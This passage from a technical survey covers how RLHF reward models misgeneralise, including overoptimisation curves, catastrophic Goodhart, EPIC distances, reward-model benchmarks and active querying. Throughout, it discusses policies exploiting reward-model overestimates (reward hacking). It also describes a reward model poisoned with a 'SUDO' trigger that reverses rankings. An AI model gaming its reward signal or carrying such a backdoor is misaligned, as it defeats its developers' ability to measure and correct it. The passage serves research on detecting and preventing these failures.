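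where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. After they weighted the differences so that very improbable tokens didn't dominate, "Freedom" came first out of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" second to last. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

The team trained its own Llama and Gemma reward models with identical data and settings to measure how far preference data can override this starting point. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000. A pair of models from other researchers kept a large gap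 after more than 630,000, but their training method was designed to preserve the original model's language abilities and may have preserved its values too.

Two developers who use the same preferences and the same training method can get reward models with different values if they start from different language models. As in the quality-and-length example, the starting point matters when the data leave a question open. Preference datasets may contain few comparisons that bear on whether freedom matters more than love, and neither ranking is plainly wrong. However, scores for single words are weak evidence of how much these values affect the ranking of full-length answers, which differ in many other qualities.

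## What does optimisation do to a reward model's errors?

Optimisation magnifies a reward model's overestimates. Training pushes the policy towards answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The largest overestimates tend to occur where the reward model had little training data, so the policy moves towards answers that the reward model scores least accurately.

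### Why high scores include overestimates

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a simple case in which the score is the true reward plus an independent random error. If both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, answers with score $s$ have an average true reward of

$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of error}}$$

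If the true reward and the error have equal variance, an answer that scores 3 has, on average, a true reward of 1.5 and an error of 1.5.

If the errors are twice as large for an unfamiliar kind of answer, about 9% of the unfamiliar answers score above 3, compared with 1.7% of the familiar ones, although both kinds are equally good on average. An unfamiliar answer that scores 3 has an average true reward of only 0.6. A policy optimised for high scores will therefore favour unfamiliar answers, and will gain less true reward from them than from familiar answers with the same scores.

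If the policy only produces answers similar to those in the reward model's training data, random errors in the score slow the rise in true reward but don't reverse it. In their experiments, however, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward eventually fell. They attribute this mainly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may infer that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then write answers much longer than any in the data.

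They expect a spurious feature that only accompanies quality to behave more like random error, with the policy producing more of the feature but getting no better. On this view, causal confusion does the most damage when a policy can push a feature to extremes and quality falls as a result, as happened with the spinning robot arm's angular velocity.

### An example with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The learned reward puts 60% of its weight on the chance that an answer is acceptable and 40% on a spurious feature.

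| Answer | Original probability | Chance it is acceptable | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The rare answer is the worst of the three but has the highest learned reward. A policy trained with a KL penalty doesn't move to it all at once. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the policy that maximises the learned reward minus the penalty:

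$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty (written $\beta$ in the earlier formula for RLHF). Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the faster that factor grows.

The example also shows how a reward model's accuracy changes as the policy moves. Let $A$ be the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. The accuracy gap is then

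$$A(\text{pairs from the training data}) - A(\text{pairs of the policy's own outputs})$$

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes measuring the accuracy on the policy's own outputs every 50 training steps, with a more trusted reward model supplying the correct rankings. In Gans's example, the true ranking is known. If the training pairs come from the original policy, the formula gives these results:

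| Penalty $\lambda$ | Good | Mediocre | Rare | Average acceptability | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 | 80% |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.86 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 | 0% |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 | 0% |

As the penalty weakens, the policy first shifts from the mediocre answer to the good one, and average acceptability rises. It then shifts from the good answer to the rare one, and average acceptability falls towards 0.4 even though the learned reward keeps rising.

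Accuracy falls much earlier than quality. When $\lambda$ is 0.035, the policy is close to its best, but the reward model ranks only 20% of the policy's pairs correctly. The policy has almost stopped giving the mediocre answer, so most of the remaining pairs are ones the reward model gets wrong. A large accuracy gap is therefore a warning that further optimisation may do harm, but it doesn't show that the policy has already become worse.

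### Why a low average error is not enough

Regret is the amount by which a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible. Suppose a policy always picks the answer with the highest learned reward. Let $e$ be the average size of the reward model's errors on the training data, and let $p$ be the probability of the rarest answer in those data. Then

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{e}{p}$$

The policy can pick a wrong answer only if the reward model overrates that answer, underrates the best one, or both. The two errors must sum to at least the regret. Each answer makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, so together the errors add at least $p$ times the regret to the average error.

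If the rarest answer makes up 1% of the data and the average error is 0.001, regret is at most 0.1. If the rarest answer makes up one millionth of the data, the bound is 1,000, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. Low error on the training data therefore guarantees low regret only if the data cover every answer well enough. No preference dataset can do that, because there are far too many possible texts.

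A KL penalty makes it harder for a rare answer to take over, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. From the formula for the penalised policy, an answer with original probability $\varepsilon$ takes up half of the policy's output once its learned reward exceeds that of the other answers by about

$$\lambda \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, this is 0.69. If the answer is just as rare in the training data, overrating it by 0.69 adds less than a millionth to the average error, so a test on similar data would almost certainly miss it.

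### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes during optimisation. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work as the source of truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

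They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the original policy, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence as

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats as an upper bound. Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

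Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation.

For illustration, take best-of-n with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The true reward is 0.83 at $n = 10$ and peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, or about 147 answers. It then falls to 0.92 at $n$ = 2,000 and 0.66 at $n$ = 60,000. The proxy score never falls, because the best of a larger set can't score lower, so a developer who saw only that score would have no reason to stop at 147.

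Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

Larger proxies reached higher true rewards and had a smaller $\beta$. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger model therefore did not seem to exploit errors sooner, which is reassuring, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

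KL divergence doesn't measure optimisation equally well for every method. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement. The two methods' results looked more alike when compared by proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The gold model was a learned reward model from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies. Gao and colleagues note that reward models' errors may be correlated, and exploiting an error that a proxy shared with the gold model would not lower the gold score. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

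### Tests on newer models

These curves date from the GPT-3 period, but over-optimisation also appears with newer models. *APLOT* (2025) describes a best-of-n test with a 27-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With several standard training methods, the gold score levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2, which corresponds to choosing from only about 19 answers.

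Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve fitted to reinforcement learning also fits direct methods such as DPO when GPT-4's judgements replace gold scores.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly

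$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log (pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes $\log(pM)$, moving further from the original policy brings no benefit. More data allow more optimisation, but the returns diminish very quickly. If $p$ is 1, doubling the gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

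The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Best-of-n was run with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so that result can't separate the two formulas. Tests on the larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse in every setting.

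However, Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset had two prompts and the largest had 1,000, so the improvement may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. They also did not use human labels or a trained policy.

Their theory also shows that scarce data needn't cause over-optimisation. The reward model in their proof gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons, so an answer about which the data reveal nothing gets an average score. The policy's average score then equals its average true reward, and further optimisation stops helping but does no harm. An ordinary reward network has no such safeguard and can give an answer a very high score even when the data reveal nothing about it, as the reward delusions in the grid experiments showed.

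### What a KL penalty can prevent

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It made the policy stop moving away from the original policy sooner, but at any given distance the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Stopping early can still help, as it did in Laidlaw and colleagues' language model test. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the damage a wrong reward can do without correcting the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training with rule-based rewards has succeeded without a penalty.

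The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy.

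Their proof uses a policy that behaves normally nearly always but occasionally gives an answer with a huge error. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed. If 1% of the policy's answers have errors above 1,000, its average score rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If 0.001% of its answers have errors above a million, the score rises by the same amount at a divergence of 0.0003. If the chance is instead $e^{-t}$, which is light-tailed, raising the average score by 10 this way requires a divergence of about 10, whether the large errors occur in 1% or 0.001% of answers.

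If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the original must earn almost the same true reward, though its learned reward can be enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit if the errors and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

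The team examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. On text written by a language model, the larger model's scores were roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The team also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain less than 0.03 in reward. This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in the larger model, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Developers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward.

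Light tails don't prevent ordinary over-optimisation, however. Every reward in Gans's example lies between 0 and 1, and the policy still gets worse. The independence assumption fails there, because the worst answer has the largest overestimate. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence also explains Gao and colleagues' curves. They give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only answers of middling quality have any error. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors, and stronger selection doesn't keep improving the answers.

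Even when the theorem applies, it proves only that a bad policy exists. Kwa and colleagues think reinforcement learning is more likely to move far from the original policy than to find one of these policies that barely differ from it but get huge scores.

### New labels and joint training

Developers can correct overestimates by collecting comparisons of the optimised policy's answers and retraining the reward model on them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls this iterated RLHF and finds that, when the labelling budget is limited, the choice of outputs to label determines the regret.

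In Gans's example, that choice changes how often developers compare the good answer with the rare one. Only 2% of pairs drawn at random from the original policy make this comparison, against 43% of pairs drawn from the policy trained with $\lambda$ at 0.005. People would usually prefer the good answer, so the reward model would soon learn to score the rare one lower. The trained policy favours overrated answers, so sampling from it is an efficient way to find them.

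Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final true reward rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, $\beta$ at 0.25 and $d$ at 10, one round gives a true reward of 4.2 and four rounds give 7.7. These figures are calculated, not experimental. The calculation assumes that every new reward model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and that distances add up across rounds, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

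New labels are much less effective at correcting underestimates. If the reward model underrates an answer, the policy learns to avoid it, so the answer rarely appears in later comparisons. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and equally good, but the reward model scores one of them 0.18 too low. With $\lambda$ at 0.02, the policy gives that answer about once in 8,000 attempts, and only about one random pair in 4,000 compares the two. Joint training can therefore preserve the error, because the low score keeps the answer out of the comparisons that could correct it.

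Retraining a reward model only on recent comparisons can also make its scores for older behaviour less accurate, and the policy may then return to a mistake that people corrected several rounds earlier. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data prevents this, though it wasn't enough to correct the behaviour of Tien and colleagues' robot.

Comparisons with a fixed reference policy, like those Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, can bring underrated behaviour back into the data, but only if the reference policy produces that behaviour often enough for people to judge it.

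## Can misgeneralisation be detected before a policy is trained?

Tests can only partly detect misgeneralisation before a policy is trained. Some identify poor reward models, but none reliably predicts how good a policy will be after reinforcement learning.

Training a policy and watching what it does is an expensive way to test a learned reward, and the result can mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons. A policy may do badly under a good reward because reinforcement learning failed, and it may do well under a bad one. Suppose a person wants a robot to prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The error has no effect while the robot can reach A, but if a locked door later cuts A off, the robot goes to C, the worst of the three. A good test before training would therefore predict how well policies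 trained on the reward will actually do, ideally in new environments too.

The usual test, accuracy on held-out comparisons, is weak. Tien and colleagues showed with robots that the more accurate of two reward models can produce the worse policy. Accuracy also gives every pair the same weight, so errors about rare behaviour barely affect it, even though optimisation can make that behaviour common.

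### EPIC: measuring the distance to the true reward

Researchers who know the true reward can compare the learned reward with it directly, without training a policy. Comparing the raw outputs doesn't work, because rescaling and potential shaping can change every output without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes both kinds of difference.

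The first step removes shaping by converting each reward function to a standard form:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar{m}$$

Here $R$ is the original reward, and $m(s)$ is the average reward for a move that starts in state $s$, with the action and next state drawn at random from distributions the researcher chooses. $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random starting states. The three added terms cancel the shaping from any potential. For example, the robot gets a shaping bonus of 9 for entering the hall, where the potential is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In a building with one other room, whose potential is zero, the added terms are −4.95, −4.5 and +0.45 if the researcher draws both rooms equally often and the reward consists only of shaping. They sum to −9, so the standardised reward for entering the hall is zero.

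The second step removes scale. The researcher calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in shaping and scale, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret:

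$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

$\lVert R \rVert$ is the overall size of the true reward. $K$ is the largest ratio, across all transitions, of how often the optimal policies for the two rewards make a transition to how often the coverage distribution includes it. Like the earlier bound on regret, the guarantee is weak if the test rarely covers a transition that those policies make often. In a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, even if the test covers every conceivable transition equally, the only general guarantee is that $K$ is at most 40,000.

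Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulation in which an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models, two of them with adversarial methods that infer a reward from demonstrations. They also designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to defeat their method. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and how much true reward policies earned when trained on it. Policies trained on the true reward earned −5.2.

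| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on true reward | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

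Among the four learned rewards, those with a small EPIC distance produced good policies, including in a second maze with the wall in a different place. EPIC detected a relearning failure without the need to train a new agent, even though the policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards had done well. However, the comparison covered only two good rewards and two very poor ones, so it doesn't show whether EPIC can detect smaller differences.

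Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Experts almost never go there, and random movement seldom leads there. Under either the expert or the random coverage distribution, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. The difference showed up only under the mixture. Tien and colleagues had the same difficulty in the Feeding task, where the transitions that made EPIC informative were available only after training.

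Wider coverage creates another problem because the averages in EPIC's first step combine states at random, including pairs that no single move could connect, such as opposite ends of a maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC therefore evaluates reward models outside their training distribution, where their outputs are inaccurate.

EPIC's main limitation is that it needs the true reward, and developers usually learn a reward because they can't write the true one down. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a reward model trained on a large human dataset as a substitute. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward, using it changes any measured distance by at most 0.05, but checking this also requires the true reward. They also suggest comparing reward models trained in different ways, since a result is more likely to be correct if several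 methods reach it. This fails if the methods share a flaw in their data. In the quality-and-length example, every model that started from zero would learn the same wrong weights.

### Benchmarks for language models

Chatbot developers rely on benchmarks, which are collections of answers already marked as better or worse. RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In the first five, the reward model must give its highest score to the one acceptable answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each prompt in the ties area has several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. To do well on these, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the differences among the correct answers.

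About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them already. The right and wrong answers come from 20 language models, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on.

A Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score in their results, 84.1. It scored 98.4 on staying on topic but only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5. A Skywork model built on Llama still led the benchmark in March 2026 even though it penalised hedging excessively, so a top score doesn't rule out serious errors.

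Malik and colleagues then measured how well the benchmark predicts results in best-of-n sampling. Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

This evidence is strong when optimisation is mild. Choosing from 16 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1.8, just short of the point where the true reward stopped rising in the best-of-n tests on newer models. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, so a high correlation was easier to obtain than it would be among only the best few.

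The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies on 17 reward models, starting from a Tulu model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The lowest-scoring reward models tended to produce worse policies. But suitable reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies about as good as one trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3.

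Malik and colleagues found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different versions of Llama. Tulu and Llama Instruct both derive from the same Llama base model, yet reward models built on Llama Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in reinforcement learning. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score can't reflect either mismatch, since both depend on the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than using the model itself.

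Other benchmarks also predict best-of-n results better than reinforcement learning results. The original RewardBench may even mislead, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks correlated at 0.97 for the 17 reward models they had trained for reinforcement learning, but agreed less well for other developers' models. They suspect that developers had optimised for the older benchmark, which would be the same failure as over-optimising a reward model.

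Gehrmann suggests changing how benchmarks combine results, because earlier work found that pessimistic scores predict later performance better than averages do. This makes sense if policies exploit a reward model's weakest area. He also criticises benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, for not testing whether the sizes of score differences are meaningful. This is only partly fair to RewardBench 2, whose questions about ties do measure score differences.

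### Correct rankings with too little spread

Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still train a policy slowly, so the size of the score differences matters. Suppose a policy usually gives one of four answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows, from worst answer to best.

| Reward model | Scores | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
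| First | 0.500, 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 | 6 of 6 | 0.00000125 |
| Second | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 | 5 of 6 | 0.0125 |

The second model makes a mistake, but its scores have 10,000 times the variance of the first model's. If the variances are similar on other prompts, Razin and colleagues' lower limit on training time is about 22 times as long for the first model. Multiplying all of the first model's scores by 100 would raise their variance to match the second model's, but it would also make its errors on answers outside these four larger relative to the KL penalty.

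Developers can measure the variance of a reward model's scores before training, without labels, by sampling several answers per prompt from the starting policy and scoring them. But the variance depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for training one policy may work poorly for another. High variance also doesn't mean that the scores are right. For example, a reward model that scores answers only by length will give long and short answers very different scores.

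### Changing the answer or the behaviour

Other tests change something that shouldn't affect the ranking and check whether it does. *RM-Bench* (2024) varies the style and length of answers. In a best-of-n test with a 13-billion-parameter Tulu model, described in the paper's appendix, reward models that scored higher on the benchmark selected better solutions to maths and programming problems. For the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used in reinforcement learning, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.96, so the two tests rank reward models similarly.

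A related benchmark, reWordBench, paraphrases RewardBench's material or adds typos to it. Malik and colleagues cite it as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle. If a harmless paraphrase changes a reward model's ranking of two answers, the two rankings can't both be right, so the test reveals an error even if nobody knows which answer is better. But a reward model that consistently prefers the wrong answer passes such a test.

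For robots and games, Wehner and colleagues generate alternative behaviour instead of alternative text. Their tool takes part of a recorded trajectory and searches for a different course of action from the same state. It then shows both with their average rewards. If a car gets an average reward of 4 for driving straight and would have got 2 for swerving, a person might guess that the reward model penalises swerving. The search favours alternatives that change the reward a lot, stay close to the original and resemble what a trained policy might do.

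They tested the tool on a reward learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. Small neural networks took the place of human users. After the networks had learned from 800 of these comparisons, their predictions of the reward for new behaviour had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual outputs, which accounts for only 36% of the variation. The comparisons chosen by the search worked better than random ones, but the networks evidently missed much of what determined the reward.

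This experiment has not shown that people would understand the reward better or predict which policies fail. The tool also needs a policy already trained on the learned reward, so it can help developers before release but not before training.

### Finding unstable preferences inside the model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a project at ETH Zürich, looks for signs of unreliable rankings in a reward model's internal activity. The researchers call a preference unstable if a change that leaves the meaning intact reverses it. They produced such reversals in three ways:

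- They found the words that most affected the score and had GPT-4o rephrase them, repeating this until the ranking reversed.
- They added a warning to the better answer and a reassuring sentence to the worse one.
- In a reward model that other researchers had deliberately poisoned during training, they inserted the trigger word "SUDO" into the prompt.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the reward model's internal numbers $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero:

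$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training finds weights $W$ and $b$ that let a second set of weights approximately reconstruct $h$ from $z$. Each number in $h$ mixes several features, but researchers hope each entry of $z$ represents a single recognisable one.

For each pair of answers, the researchers took the difference between the two lists and trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from untouched ones. On paraphrased answers from a safety dataset, classifiers using $h$ were right only 51% to 56% of the time across four reward models, while those using $z$ were right 92% to 95% of the time. On paraphrased answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, the ranges were 68% to 82% for $h$ and 79% to 96% for $z$.

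These results show that classifiers can recognise the altered pairs, but not necessarily that they do so by detecting instability. The classifiers compared untouched pairs with altered pairs in which the ranking had reversed, so they could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of rewriting. Comparing altered pairs in which the ranking reversed with altered pairs in which it did not would help to settle this. The added warnings raise a different doubt, since a person might reasonably trust an answer less if it comes with a warning that it may be misleading.

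The researchers also tried two corrections that don't require retraining the reward model. One suppresses the features in $z$ that the alterations increase most. The other uses all the features to learn an adjustment to the score, with a penalty that keeps the adjustment small on untouched pairs. The table shows how often the Skywork Llama reward model ranked safety answers correctly. Before correction, the rate is 100% on untouched pairs and 0% on altered ones because the researchers kept only pairs whose ranking the alteration had reversed, so these figures don't measure how common instability is. The RewardBench 2 figures come from the researchers' own evaluation and are somewhat higher than those of Malik and colleagues.

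| Correction | Alteration | Untouched pairs | Altered pairs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 100% | 0% | 87.0% |
| Suppress features | Paraphrase | 85.8% | 29.5% | 81.4% |
| Suppress features | Added sentence | 83.9% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Learned adjustment | Paraphrase | 93.8% | 20.5% | 87.1% |
| Learned adjustment | Added sentence | 96.1% | 81.3% | 86.4% |

The learned adjustment repaired most rankings reversed by added sentences and did little harm elsewhere, but both corrections repaired less than a third of those reversed by paraphrasing. Suppressing features can also greatly reduce accuracy. In a smaller Skywork model built on Qwen, the version of suppression for paraphrased safety answers lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%. Suppression worked best on the poisoned model, where it repaired 95% of the rankings that the trigger word had reversed.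 A single trigger probably activates a few distinct features, while a paraphrase changes many features slightly.

The main experiments didn't include training a policy, so it isn't known whether a reward model with fewer detected instabilities would produce a better policy. The paper suggests monitoring the unstable features during RLHF as future work.

### When the test repeats the training signal

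Most ways of checking a reward model depend on human approval, which was also used to train it. Casper and colleagues warn that failures in training and evaluation will therefore be correlated. For example, evaluators who misjudge a robot hand from one camera angle during training will misjudge the finished policy from the same angle. Casper and colleagues still class evaluating reward models as a tractable problem, meaning that better methods could address it within RLHF.

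AI judges can create the same circularity. Malik and colleagues found that training on the Tulu preference data improved reward models' factuality scores more than training on the Skywork data. GPT-4o supplied the Tulu preferences and helped label the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, so some of that advantage could come from agreeing with GPT-4o rather than from recognising facts. Such agreement is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had to agree with the factuality labels, and factuality scores predicted best-of-n results better than scores on any other part of the benchmark.

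EPIC avoids the circularity when researchers know the true reward, which in practice limits it to simulations and games. Benchmark questions avoid it when a program can check the answer, as with many of the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, and so do best-of-n tests on maths and programming problems with known solutions. Developers need a learned reward least for these tasks. Paraphrasing tests partly avoid the circularity because they can expose a contradiction without anyone judging which answer is better. No program can check the quality of an essay or personal advice, so an independent test needs judges who know something the original labellers didn't, such as whether the advice worked.

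## How far does better feedback help?

Better feedback can stop a reward model from relying on a spurious feature if the feedback includes comparisons in which that feature and quality vary separately. These comparisons are fairly easy to write once someone has identified the feature, but harder to get before then. They also help only if someone can label them correctly.

In the quality-and-length example, a thousand more pairs of the usual kind would not help distinguish the true weights, (2, 0), from the wrong weights, (1, 1). But if a person prefers an answer that is one unit better and three units shorter, the odds in favour of the true weights rise about sevenfold.

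### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Active querying means selecting the comparisons that should be most informative. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti tested it on six small gridworld tasks with planted spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Most recordings show the agent doing well, and when it walks to the goal and stops there, the water becomes still. A reward model can therefore learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

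The IMPEC method uses a reward model that keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. IMPEC selects the recording whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty about those weights. The labeller then compares this recording with ones already ranked until its place in the ranking is clear. That place also settles comparisons the labeller didn't make. For example, placing a thirtieth recording takes about five answers and yields 29 labels, one for each recording already ranked.

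With 300 answers in total, policies trained on IMPEC's rewards earned 17.7 on average in a task with lava to avoid, compared with 8.7 for randomly chosen pairs. The statistically clearest gain was from 3.5 to 7.2, in a task where the goal was usually in one place during training but could be anywhere in the test. Every method did badly in a task about finding the right door.

These averages depend mostly on how often a run failed completely. Chen and colleagues counted failures in 25 runs of each version:

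| Method | Failed runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 6 |
| Active selection of pairs, no ranking | 6 |
| Ranking, no active selection | 4 |
| Active selection and ranking, no implied labels | 3 |
| Full IMPEC | 2 |

Active selection alone was no better than choosing pairs at random. The difference between two failures and six is only weak evidence for the full method (p = 0.082).

Collecting more random pairs also worked, but some runs still failed with 900 pairs, and results became as consistent as IMPEC's only with 1,500. Chen and colleagues call this ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only its 150 initial pairs. IMPEC used another 150 answers for ranking, so the random pairs took about five times as much labelling.

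IMPEC can work without anyone naming the spurious feature. But it selects from existing recordings, so some of them must show the feature without the goal, such as an agent standing still in the wrong place. It also needs consistent labels, because one wrong answer can misplace a recording and produce many wrong implied labels. Chen and colleagues kept label noise low and list sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

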